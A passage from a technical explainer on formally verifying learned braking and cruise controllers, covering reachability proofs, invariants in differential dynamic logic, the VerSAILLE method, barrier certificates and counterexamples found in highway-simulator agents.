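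More fundamentally, the team fitted the plant model to a simulated car and did not bound the model's error, so applying the result to a real car would first require a conformance test of the kind described earlier.

### Brakes that work from images

The 2019 controller receives the exact distance to the obstacle. Feiyang Cai, who worked on that study, later studied the same kind of emergency stop with controllers that receive a camera image instead. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replaced the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the distance and four other numbers, which represent everything else that can change in the scene. Each of the four may vary by only 0.01 in either direction. The generator, controller and plant then form one large network whose inputs are again a few numbers. The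 team acknowledges that a proof about generated images does not guarantee safety with real ones.

They also changed the requirement so that the car must come to rest before the distance reaches zero, which means a proof has to cover the whole stop. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and ran 5,000 simulations from every cell. For a convolutional controller that issues 20 commands a second, collisions occurred in simulations from 3,463 cells, leaving 6,537 as candidates for a proof.

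Computing one step at a time and rounding each result outwards to whole cells proved no cell safe, not even for a nearly stationary car 60 m from the obstacle. A car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 cm in a step, but once it crosses into the next cell, the method has to assume it could be anywhere in that cell. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Cai and colleagues therefore chained several steps into one network and rounded only at the end. Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe and chaining three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. A fourth step would have made the network too large to analyse in practice.

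The creeping is less severe when the controller acts less often, because the car's state changes more between roundings. Three-step chains left 38.7% of cells undecided at the original rate, but only 7.4% at 10 commands a second and 3.5% at 5. The slower controllers braked slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation. A designer may therefore have to choose between slightly better braking and much easier verification.

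### How much of the proof depends on the brake?

*Closing the Loop* applied a newer method to the 3,868 undecided cells and settled 1,116 of them, leaving 2,752. A simple argument about the plant settled 1,105 of the 1,116. The brake command cannot be negative, and the plant includes drag, so the car loses some speed at every step whatever the network does. If drag alone would stop the car in time, the cell is safe. This argument takes microseconds to check. The other 11 cells required analyzing the network.

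Many of the cells proved earlier may be of the same kind. The published deceleration is 0.009u + 0.0042, where u is the brake command, between 0 and 1, and the constant is the drag. If the units are metres and seconds, the deceleration is at most 0.0132 m/s², and a car travelling at 2 m/s would need about 150 m to stop, which contradicts the simulations. The formula makes sense if it gives the speed lost per step as a fraction of 30 m/s, the top speed on the grid. Full braking is then 7.9 m/s², which is more realistic than the 2019 figure, and drag is 2.5 m/s², far more than a real car experiences at these speeds.

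This interpretation also explains the sudden improvement with three-step chains. After each rounding, the method must treat the car as travelling at the top speed of its cell, so the proof makes progress only if the car loses at least 0.3 m/s, the height of a cell, before the next rounding. Drag slows the car by only 0.25 m/s in two steps, but by 0.38 m/s in three.

With the same figures, drag alone stops the car in time from about 3,770 cells, and the two studies together have proved 3,785 cells safe. The match is inferred from the published coefficients, but it suggests that nearly all the cells proved safe so far for the 20-command convolutional brake would be safe even if the brake never worked. However, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe for a controller with transformer layers, the type used in language models. If its plant has the same drag, well over a thousand of those cells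 are safe only because the controller brakes.

The no-braking column for the 2019 study also suggests rerunning the proof with the brake command fixed at zero before crediting a learned brake with the result. Any property that still holds without braking depends on the plant and the time horizon, not on the learned controller.

### Other ways to analyse an emergency brake

All the results so far treat every permitted starting state alike. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues attach a probability distribution to the stars so that the verifier can calculate how likely a violation is. They say the tool can do this for the learned emergency brake, but their published results are for cruise control, where one requirement held with a probability of 0.9512. Such a probability is useful when some starting states are unsafe but rare. Its accuracy depends on the assumed distribution, which for emergency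 stops would have to come from real driving data.

Other researchers have used learning in a different part of the system or relied on a simpler component for safety. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) examines a car in which a learned detector looks for obstacles and a hand-written rule chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking. The car does not brake when the detector misses the obstacle, so the probability of a collision depends heavily on how often the detector misses it and for how many steps in a row.

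*ScenicProver* (2025) divides an emergency braking system into perception, control and brakes, and gives each part a contract, a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions. The control system must brake whenever the vehicle ahead appears too close. A small filter after the main controller enforces this, and the proof assistant Lean 4 verifies the filter. The main controller is a conventional one, but the proof assumes nothing about it, so a learned controller could in principle replace it without a new proof of that contract. The guarantee would then come from the filter, whereas Tran and colleagues wanted to prove it of the network itself.

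*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) applies a form of hazard analysis to another emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers consider the ways a control action could be dangerous, for example by coming too late, and look for causes anywhere in the system, including the sensors and the training. The analysis produces a list of hazards to address and offers no guarantee about any particular drive. But it can reveal problems that a two-variable plant cannot represent, such as an obstacle that the car never detects.

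## Can a controller be proved safe for a journey of any length?

The 60-step proof for the learned emergency brake covers four seconds of driving, but a cruise controller may follow other cars for hours. At 15 commands a second, an hour of driving is 54,000 steps. At 2.1 s per step, the boxed star algorithm would need about 31 hours to analyze them, and its results would become too inaccurate to use long before it finished.

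Repeating a four-second proof doesn't solve the problem, because the proof starts from a particular set of states and the car may no longer be in that set when the four seconds are up. To cover a trip of any length, one needs an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. A useful invariant meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
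- If the car is in the set when the controller issues a command, it stays in the set until the next command.

The car is in the set at the first command, so it is still there at the second, and therefore at the third and every later command. Only the last condition involves motion, and it covers a single control cycle, so errors have no time to build up. But it must hold for every state in the set, including states the car would rarely reach.

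A reachable-set computation sometimes produces an invariant on its own. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for an unlimited horizon if all the states computed for one step lie within the set for the previous step, because later steps then add no new states. For braking, however, an invariant follows directly from the stopping distance.

### An invariant for braking

Teuber and colleagues work with a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed (positive when the gap is shrinking) and a the follower's acceleration:

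p′ = −v

v′ = a

The follower can accelerate at up to A and brake at up to B, and it receives a new command at least every T seconds. Full braking removes a closing speed of v within v²/(2B) metres, so the follower can still avoid a collision if

2Bp ≥ v²

This is the stopping margin from earlier, multiplied by 2B. To see how it changes during a drive, let D = 2Bp − v². Then

D′ = 2Bp′ − 2vv′ = −2v(a + B)

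Under full braking, a = −B and D stays constant, so a car with D ≥ 0 can keep D ≥ 0 for as long as necessary by braking fully. D falls if the gap is closing and the car brakes less than fully, but it never falls while the gap is opening.

The controller may thus use up D, as long as enough remains at the next command. By then the gap is p − vT − aT²/2 and the closing speed is v + aT, so full braking is still sufficient if

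2B(p − vT − aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²

A controller keeps D ≥ 0 at every command if it issues only commands that pass this test and otherwise brakes fully. For example, with B = 8 m/s², T = 0.5 s, a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car may coast for the first half-second, because the gap will then be 30 m and the two sides of the test will be 480 and 400. It may not coast for another half-second, because the gap would fall to 20 m and the two sides would be 320 and 400. It must instead brake at about 3.8 m/s² or harder. If it brakes at only that rate, it will need full braking from the next command onwards.

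The moments between commands need a separate argument. If the gap only closes during the cycle, D is lowest at the end, where the test applies. If the gap only opens, D is lowest at the start. If it opens and then closes, D is lowest at either the start or the end. The test can miss a collision when the car brakes hard enough to turn a closing gap into an opening one within the cycle. Suppose the same car is closing at 2 m/s with a gap of 32 cm and brakes at 6 m/s². Half a second later the gap is calculated as 7 cm and opening at 1 m/s, which passes the test. But the car would have needed 33 cm to match the speed of the car ahead, which takes a third of a second, so the two would already have collided. In this case the controller must also check that p is at least v²/(2|a|), the distance in which the chosen braking removes the closing speed.

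With this addition, 2Bp ≥ v² holds at every moment. Since v² is never negative, neither is p, and the cars never overlap. If the two sides are equal, full braking ends with the bumpers just touching at equal speeds, so proving p > 0 requires the strict inequality 2Bp > v². The argument doesn't depend on how many commands have been issued, so it holds for a journey of any length.

The invariant is slightly too small. It squares the speed, so it also excludes harmless states in which the gap is small but opening quickly, such as when a faster car has just cut in. A proof that starts from this invariant does not cover those states.

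### Differential dynamic logic

It is easy to miss a case like the collision between two commands when writing such a proof by hand. Differential dynamic logic, usually shortened to dL, is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computation with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X checks every step. It describes a system as a hybrid program made of these parts:

| Program | Meaning |
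|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = f & Q | Let x change at the rate f for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including none |

If α is a program and φ a statement, then [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. The safety of the cruise controller becomes

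start → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

In words, from every permitted starting state, the gap is positive however many times the controller and the plant take turns. The star allows any number of these turns, so the horizon is unlimited. The plant consists of the two equations of motion and a clock that may run for at most T seconds. Because the plant may stop at any moment before then, the statement also covers the time between commands.

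For the control part, Teuber and colleagues use a control envelope that allows the follower to do one of three things:

- brake fully, without any condition
- hold its speed, if full braking will still be sufficient T seconds later
- choose any acceleration from −B to A that passes the test above, including the check between commands

To prove a statement about a loop, the user supplies an invariant, and the three conditions at the start of this section become separate proof tasks. KeYmaera X can prove the third by reasoning about rates of change, as in the calculation of D′ above, without solving the equations of motion. dL therefore also works for plants whose equations have no closed-form solution.

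Prebet and colleagues recommend making an envelope as permissive as the proof allows, since one proof then covers a family of controllers. But that proof does not show that any particular neural network belongs to the family.

### From the envelope to a formula

One could write a network as a hybrid program and reason about it in KeYmaera X directly, but nobody wants to guide a proof through thousands of weights. ModelPlex, a method built on dL, avoids this. It takes the envelope and derives a formula in ordinary arithmetic that compares the values before and after a control decision. If a⁺ is the newly chosen acceleration, the formula for the cruise controller is true in these cases:

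- a⁺ = −B
- a⁺ = 0 and 2B(p − vT) > v²
- −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and a⁺ passes the test for the end of the cycle and the check between commands

The formula also requires the controller to leave p and v unchanged, because software can command an acceleration but cannot move the car directly. Whenever the formula is true, the envelope permits the controller's decision, so the safety proof covers it. ModelPlex derives the formula using the proof rules of dL, so the translation introduces no errors.

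Evaluating the formula takes a few multiplications. ModelPlex was designed to check a controller's decisions while it runs, which is one remedy for a failed proof. Teuber and colleagues instead use the formula before the car drives.

### VerSAILLE

They call their method VerSAILLE, for Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes. It has five steps:

1. Prove in dL that a control envelope is safe, or take a proved envelope from the literature, and keep the invariant.
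2. Derive the monitor formula with ModelPlex.
3. Replace a⁺ in the formula with the network's output g(p, v). The network must make the formula true for every p and v in the invariant.
4. Use a network verifier to search for an input that lies in the invariant but makes the formula false.
5. If there is no such input, conclude that the network is safe in the closed loop for an unlimited time.

The search in step 4 is an open-loop check, but unlike most such checks it can prove that the car is safe, because the formula already accounts for the car's motion. Under the formula, a command is acceptable only if full braking will still be enough afterwards.

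Restricting the search to the invariant makes the task easier, because the network's behavior doesn't matter in states where a crash is already unavoidable. A car that has obeyed the formula so far never reaches those states.

The conclusion in step 5 rests on a theorem. Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. If the search finds nothing, the envelope allows every decision this program can make, so the dL proof already covers every drive with the network. The theorem applies to networks with most common types of unit, not only ReLUs. The first two steps do not depend on the network, so a team that retrains it only has to repeat the search. Prebet and colleagues have since applied the method to two highway-driving networks, with a lead car that changes speed.

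KeYmaera X proves the statement about the car, and a different tool proves the statement about the network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out that the argument joining the two proofs exists only on paper, so if the tools interpreted the condition slightly differently, the mismatch would go undetected. Their team, which includes Teuber, therefore wrote the condition once, in a language called Vehicle, and translated it automatically for both the network verifier and the proof assistant.

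Their example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per unit of time, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous one x₁ and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car never leaves the road if this output is within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀ whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. They proved this in four general-purpose proof assistants. The car model uses discrete time steps, but they also proved a medical device safe in continuous time. *Vancomycert* lists VerSAILLE among the work closest to its own study of drug dosing.

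### How Mosaic checks a polynomial condition

The condition on the cruise network contains v², (v + aT)² and several alternatives joined by "and" and "or", but standard network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement. To handle such conditions, Teuber and colleagues developed a four-stage algorithm called Mosaic and implemented it for ReLU networks in a tool named NCubeV.

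Over a limited range, Mosaic bounds each polynomial inequality between a stricter and a looser set of linear inequalities. Take p ≥ v²/(2B) with B = 100 and v between 0 and 100. The inequality holds if v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5, or if v > 50 and p ≥ 50. It is false if p is below v/2 − 12.5, the tangent to the curve at v = 50. Finer bounds leave fewer values of v and p undecided. Mosaic adds the linear inequalities to the condition and keeps the polynomial ones for later.

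Mosaic then divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap and lists the forbidden outputs for each. The network verifier analyses each region once against its whole list. A more direct approach would write out every combination of inequalities and analyse the same inputs many times. For the cruise condition, Mosaic reduces about 2,400 combinations to 20 queries. For one condition for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it reduces 39 trillion combinations to about 19,000 queries.

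An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each tile for candidate violations using only the linear inequalities. When it finds one, it returns the whole surrounding region on which the network is linear.

Some of these violations are false alarms caused by the linear bounds. But within any one region the network is a linear function, so Mosaic can substitute that function for the network in the original polynomial condition. For the cruise controller, this leaves two unknowns, the gap and the closing speed, and an exact solver can decide whether a real violation exists.

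Mosaic is sound because its linear bounds never exclude a real violation. It is complete because it checks every candidate exactly, there are finitely many regions, and statements about polynomials over the real numbers are decidable. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(M + N + 2^I) for M inequalities, N units and I inputs. Encoding the whole network for an exact solver would give 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). The cruise controllers have only two inputs, so Mosaic's exponent is roughly M + N + 4, which is far smaller than M + 2^(N + 2) when the network has many units.

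Completeness also matters in practice. For one of the aircraft networks, the linear bounds alone produced false alarms, and the team could prove the network safe only by using the exact check.

### Two cruise controllers

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise controllers by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. They checked gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, with a command at least every 0.1 s. The table gives the running times on a laptop processor for different linear bounds:

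| Linear bounds | 2 × 64 units | 4 × 64 units | 4 × 64 units, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s |
| Coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s |
| Medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s |
| Fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s |

Coarse bounds always helped, especially with the larger networks. For the original four-layer network, they reduced the number of false alarms the exact check had to dismiss from 5,658 to 1,889. Finer bounds sometimes saved time, but they also create more tiles, which sometimes added more time than the bounds saved.

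The larger network was unsafe. It issued a forbidden command for about 3% of its inputs, and NCubeV returned all the regions where this happens. In one of them, the gap is about 5 and the closing speed about 25, and simulation confirmed that the car crashes. By the test above, braking at about 22, less than a quarter of the maximum, would have been enough then. Violations like this are serious because once a closing car has left the invariant, even full braking cannot prevent the collision.

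The team also used the list of unsafe regions to repair the network, retraining it with about 13% of the training runs starting inside those regions. After two rounds, NCubeV proved the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 combined with relative speeds between −2 (closing) and 0.1 (opening).

The exception is tiny, but it affects the guarantee because an invariant argument needs a permitted action in every state of the set, and the proof does not rule out a car closing to 8 cm. Teuber and colleagues suggest a backup controller that brakes when the gap is this small. The proof for a journey of any length therefore applies to the network and the backup together, or to the network alone until the gap gets that small. It also applies only within the ranges checked, so it does not cover a car that has dropped more than 100 behind.

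The parameters limit the result further. The team set both A and B to 100. In m/s², that is about ten times gravitational acceleration, and a car closing at 25 m/s would need only 3.1 m to match the lead car's speed, compared with 39 m at a realistic 8 m/s². If one unit of length were instead 8 cm, B would be 8 m/s², but the largest gap checked would be only 8 m. The envelope's proof carries over to a real car because it holds for any positive A and B, but the check of the network doesn't carry over, so a controller for a real car would need new training and a new search with realistic values.

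### Comparison with reachability tools

Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four tools from a 2022 competition for closed-loop verification on the larger cruise problem. They tried each of the four tools with 4 to 12 configurations on 0.009% of the states. NNV proved safety for 0.1 s, a single control cycle, in 711 s. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown". NCubeV took 124 s to prove safety for the whole range of states and for an unlimited time.

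The figures come from the developers of the new method, who had more experience with their own tool than with the others. The competing versions date from 2022, and at least two have newer versions, POLAR-Express and NNV3. The extreme accelerations may also have put the competing tools at a disadvantage, because with B = 100 the speed can change by 10 in a single cycle, which spreads the reachable set quickly. The 124 s do not include the work of finding and proving the envelope, which a reachability tool does not need.

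Reachability tools are nevertheless likely to struggle here because D is constant under full braking, so a car on the edge of the invariant stays exactly on the edge. Even a small over-approximation then pushes the computed set outside the invariant, and the proof fails. Teuber and colleagues tried to avoid this in NNV by leaving out the states closest to the edge. With some settings, NNV then wrongly verified even the original network, which is known to cause crashes, because the omitted states were the most dangerous ones.

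They also gave the whole condition, including the network, to general-purpose solvers. Z3 stopped without an answer after 510 s on the original network and after about half an hour on the retrained one. Three other solvers had no answer after 12 hours, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Since these solvers accept polynomial conditions directly, their failure is good evidence that the problem is manageable because Mosaic divides it.

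### Certificates for an anti-lock brake

VerSAILLE needs a known invariant. When nobody has one, a computer can search for a function that defines it. Such a function V is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions, given here as in Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*:

- V ≤ 0 in every starting state
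- V > 0 in every unsafe state
- V is decreasing wherever V = 0

A trajectory starts where V ≤ 0 and can never cross to V > 0, so the states with V ≤ 0 form an invariant. The function v² − 2Bp almost works as V for the car that follows another. The only problem is that full braking on the boundary keeps the function constant instead of making it decrease.

A barrier certificate shows that the car never enters an unsafe state, but not that it ever stops. A Lyapunov function shows that it does stop. Its value decreases whenever the system is outside a goal, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, so the system has to approach the goal.

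Verdier, Babuška and colleagues (2019), in *Near optimal control with reachability and safety guarantees*, combined the two for a learned anti-lock brake at Delft University of Technology. The plant's three variables are the car's speed v, the wheel's rate of rotation ω and the distance covered. The tyre force depends on wheel slip, with values for asphalt under 3 mm of water. The car starts at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) and must slow within 100 m to 5 km/h, where the anti-lock system switches off.

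The controller is not a neural network. The team computed the best brake torque at 961 points on a grid of speeds and wheel speeds, with a reward for losing speed quickly, and then fitted a simple formula to the results:

torque = 1,091 − 474.4v + 152.2ω

The torque is also limited to what the brake can deliver. As the wheel slows relative to the car, ω falls and the brake eases off before the wheel locks. (The published formula has a plus sign before 474.4, which must be a misprint. The torque would then always exceed 1,091 N m, more than twice what a wet road can balance, and the wheel would lock.)

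The Lyapunov barrier function V is at most zero in every starting state and positive on the boundary of the safe set, which includes the 100 m mark. While V ≤ 0 and the car has not reached 5 km/h, V falls at a rate of at least some fixed γ > 0. It therefore can't rise to the positive values on the boundary, so the car stays within 100 m. Because V is continuous on a closed and bounded set, it has a minimum and can't fall for ever, so the car must reach 5 km/h in finite time.

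To find V, the team used genetic programming, which combines and mutates formulas and keeps the ones that score best. Each generation had 28 candidates, scored on sample states. dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, was then used to try to prove the three conditions. When it found a violation, the team added states from that region to the samples. Five of eight runs produced a valid function, in 51 to 316 minutes.

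In simulation, the controller slowed the car from 90 km/h in 81.8 m, while a locked wheel took 90 m. Both distances are below the proved limit of 100 m, so the guarantee does not show that the controller is better than no anti-lock braking. Verdier and colleagues could have chosen a tighter limit, but the solver would have needed more time and a suitable function might not exist. The proof also assumes one road surface, an exactly known mass and a controller that reacts continuously, whereas real controllers act at intervals. The team left relaxing these assumptions for future work.

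### Neural certificates

Since then, most researchers have represented the certificate as a neural network. Usually, a training algorithm fits the network to sample states, a verifier looks for violations, and the algorithm trains again on what the verifier finds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. During training, they use zonotopes to pass whole sets of states through the network, and they calculate the loss from the worst value in each set. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is proved. On 13 test problems with up to nine variables, the method succeeded in all ten attempts at each. On an eight-variable problem, FOSSIL, an established tool, succeeded in 80% of its attempts and took 48 s on average, compared with 1 s for the new method. None of the test problems includes a car or a learned controller.

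A certificate made of ReLUs raises a further difficulty, because its slope jumps at the edges of its linear regions and the condition on its rate of change is undefined there. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), listing every combination of linear regions that meet along the boundary V = 0 took more computation than any other part of an earlier solution.

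Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a much larger system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any variable or input never lowers a variable at the next step. It is then enough to check the corners of a limited number of cells. A car is monotone if the variables are closeness and closing speed, and acceleration is treated as an outside input. Adding a sensible brake controller makes the system no longer monotone, because a smaller gap then leads to harder braking and a lower speed. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but they did not test the method on a learned brake controller.

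The work closest to cars is *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, in which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify that learned controllers in a line of vehicles do not amplify disturbances, so one driver's light braking does not grow into a traffic jam further back. They also learn a model of the vehicles' dynamics from data, and tighten the certificate's condition to allow for a bounded error in that model. This stability result limits how far speeds and gaps can drift, but does not prove that the vehicles never collide.

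Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that certificate methods for continuous-time systems with network controllers had been verified only for linear controllers with a single layer. They suggested that Mosaic could check larger certificates, because these also lead to polynomial conditions on a network.

### If a safe rule is known, why use a network?

One objection to VerSAILLE is that its first step requires a rule already proved safe, and an engineer who has such a rule could simply program the car to follow it.

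An envelope leaves most decisions open. At a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the example above permits everything from coasting to full braking. The simplest way to choose is to coast until the test fails and then brake as hard as necessary, which is safe but uncomfortable. A network can learn to slow down earlier and more smoothly, or to save energy, but an engineer could also write a smooth braking rule by hand and check it against the same formula, or let an optimiser choose among the permitted commands. The case for learning therefore depends on whether the network drives better than these alternatives, but the cruise-control study measured only safety.

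Another option is to leave the network unverified and have a monitor override its forbidden commands on the road. Prebet and colleagues give several reasons to verify the network in advance instead. The car can then drive without a monitor, and the method works even where there is no obvious fallback action. The search can also show how often a network would need correcting.

For braking in a single lane, the objection is still strong. Full braking is an obvious fallback, the formula takes almost no computation, and even the retrained cruise controller needs a backup brake at very small gaps. Verifying the network mainly ensures that the backup will rarely interrupt the drive. The case for a network is stronger in aircraft collision avoidance, where it condenses a complicated strategy into a form that a small computer can run, and no single manoeuvre is safe in every encounter.

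## What has verification found in controllers that did well in simulation?

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer trained two networks to follow other cars on a simulated highway, and both drove flawlessly in the simulations they were trained for. The researchers then searched all the states from which braking could still prevent a collision and found thousands of situations in which the networks crash.

Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf set highway driving as a shared problem for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal modelling. They supplied a written specification, several trained driving agents and a configuration of highway-env, an open-source simulator in which a learned agent controls one car and fixed rules control the others.

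Prebet and colleagues worked on the single-lane version. At each control cycle, their network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, then scores three actions: brake, idle (hold the present speed) and accelerate. The car carries out the action with the highest score. NCubeV searched for states in which this action breaks the control envelope that the team had proved safe for two cars. If the car breaks the envelope, it might no longer be able to stop in time if the car ahead braked fully.

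### The first network

The team trained the first network with the simulator's default traffic. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of inputs for which the network chooses a forbidden action.

A forbidden action does not always lead to a crash. Suppose the network's car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car at 20 m/s, with one command per second and brakes that give 5 m/s² on both cars. The follower needs 90 m to stop and the lead car 40 m, so the follower can still avoid a collision if it brakes now. To idle for another second, it would need a gap of more than 80 m. If it idles anyway and the lead car keeps a steady speed, the gap shrinks to 50 m, and the follower can avoid a collision because it needs only 10 m of that to match the lead car's speed. But if the lead car brakes fully as the follower starts to idle, the follower hits it at 14 m/s, even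 if it brakes fully after that second.

The team therefore started simulations from inputs in the counterexample regions. They found 538 crashes with default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes with a lead car that made an emergency stop.

They also tested the network on 1,000 random starting states from which a crash was avoidable. The lead car made an emergency stop, and the network's car had the weakest brakes the specification allows. The network's car crashed in 996 of the runs.

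### What the training left out

Prebet and colleagues trace these failures to three features of the simulator. The first is that the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers developed to explain congestion, and so rarely brake hard. Hard braking therefore barely affects the average reward, and the network does not learn to prepare for it. Teuber and colleagues had seen the same effect in their cruise controllers.

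The second is the strength of the brakes. In training, the car always braked at full strength, but the specification allows weaker braking, so the network was never trained to start braking early enough for weaker brakes.

Finally, the team suspects that the simulator draws its starting positions and speeds from a small part of the permitted range. The 538 crashes in default traffic support this, because they occurred without unusual behaviour from the lead car and only required starting states that the simulator seldom or never produced by itself.

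The experiments do not show how much each cause contributed. The test with 996 crashes changed both the lead car's behaviour and the follower's brakes, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole result to hard-braking lead cars.

### Retraining with emergency stops

For the second network, the team changed the training to address these causes. A car had a 15% chance at each control cycle of beginning an emergency stop, which it then continued, so a stop began after about seven cycles on average. The team also made a crash avoidable from 80% of the starting states and simplified the problem by fixing the braking rate at 5 m/s². They gave the network only two layers of 16 units to keep the search for counterexamples manageable.

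In 1,000 test runs with a braking lead car, this network had no crashes. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 counterexample regions.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, lead car braking | 996 | 0 |
| Time to list the counterexamples | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes simulated from them, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
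| Crashes simulated from them, lead car braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The last two rows are not evidence that retraining made the network worse, because the team checked the first network with one other car on the road and the second with up to four, which creates many more situations where it could fail. The number of regions also depends on how each network divides up its inputs, and one large region can matter more than a hundred tiny ones. The first row also needs caution, because the team tested the second network with stronger brakes.

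### Why a thousand test runs found nothing

By the statistical rule used earlier for test drives, 1,000 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3% for drives that start as the tests did. The team drew random starting traffic from the simulator and discarded every case in which a crash was unavoidable. They had to discard so many cases that they reduced the density of cars. Thinner traffic usually means larger gaps, so the tests probably included few starts in which a fast car had barely enough room to stop.

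A test run also reaches only the states that the network's own driving leads to. If the network usually begins to brake 150 m behind a slower car, the runs rarely show what it would do at 60 m. NCubeV checks the network's command at 60 m directly, whether or not its driving would ever reduce the gap that far.

The number of inputs makes sampling even harder. Five cars have ten positions and speeds, and even if each of these could take only two values, there would be 1,024 combinations, more than the number of test runs. Cars further ahead add to the difficulty because they can change the network's choice without changing how much room its own car needs to stop. In the check of the second network, the team assumed that each of these cars was faster than the one behind it, so the counterexamples do not depend on a pile-up further ahead.

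How dangerous the counterexamples are in practice depends on how often a car gets into such states, which neither the search nor the simulations can measure. Careful driving from an ordinary start might avoid many of these states on a single lane, but on a real road another driver who cuts in can put the car into one immediately.

### A brake command that speeds the car up

The supplied agents were unsuitable for this analysis because their actions differed from those in the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator configuration that came with the agents, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the actual speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car accelerates. It starts to slow only after a second "brake" command. Prebet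 and colleagues discovered this by inspecting the agents by hand. They trained their own networks with a different setting, in which each action sets the acceleration directly.

That setting is meant to hold two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration, but it also accepts a longer list and uses only the first two entries, without warning. A programmer who enters −5, 0 and 5 for the three actions would get −5, −2.5 and 0, so the "idle" action would brake and the "accelerate" action would leave the speed unchanged.

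A brake command can also have no effect. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the designers of the case study, describes earlier experiments on a three-lane highway in which agents could choose only target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s. One agent drove without a crash in 78.5% of runs, and a set of safety rules that blocked dangerous actions raised this to 97.4%. When Vu and his co-workers replayed the remaining crashes, they found that in almost all of them the agent was commanding "slower" at 20 m/s behind an even slower car. The rules had permitted the right action, but the car could not carry it out because it was already at its lowest target speed.

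Lowering the minimum speed slightly, to 19 m/s, removed these crashes because the agent sometimes drove more slowly than the other cars, which pulled away and left it to finish the run on an empty road. A crash count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the agent would behave safely near other cars.

### Crashes that depend on the time step

When testing the second network's counterexamples, the team also simulated the car making an emergency stop instead. According to the proof, this should always prevent the crash, but the simulated car still crashed in 181 cases with default traffic and 40 with a braking lead car.

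The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. It uses Euler's method, which treats a car's speed as constant during each time step, so a braking car travels slightly too far, as in the plant that Yang and colleagues used. For a full stop from speed v with steps of h seconds, the excess is

vh/2

With ten steps per second, this error is 1.5 m for a car at 30 m/s and 1 m for a car at 20 m/s. If the faster car is following the slower one and both brake to a halt, the simulated gap ends up half a metre too small, which can produce a false crash when the following car would really stop with a few centimetres to spare. With 100 steps per second, the error in the gap falls to 5 cm. When the team used finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's outputs remained.

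The error can also hide a real collision. If a car accelerates at 5 m/s² for a second, the simulator with ten steps per second places it 25 cm too far back.

### Should the model or the simulator change?

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, but they acknowledge that this will not always be justified. They could have kept the supplied agents and built a new KeYmaera X model with target speeds, but they changed the simulator setting because the specification describes direct braking. Other projects may not have a document that shows whether the model or the simulator is correct.

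The right correction depends on how the simulator and the model differ. In the simulator, lead cars brake gently and the brakes always work at full strength. The model allows these conditions and much harsher ones, so a proof for the model would still cover the simulator in these respects. But the network is trained on too little of what the model allows, which can be corrected by making the simulated traffic more varied.

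The model excludes the accelerating brake and the Euler error, so a proof about the model does not apply to the simulated car, however well the network has learned. The Euler error should be fixed in the simulator, since real cars move continuously. The right fix for the brake command depends on the real car the network is meant to drive, so comparing the model with the simulator cannot determine it. If that car's software accepts only target speeds, the specification is wrong and the proof needs a plant that includes the speed controller.

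### Checking each action during the drive

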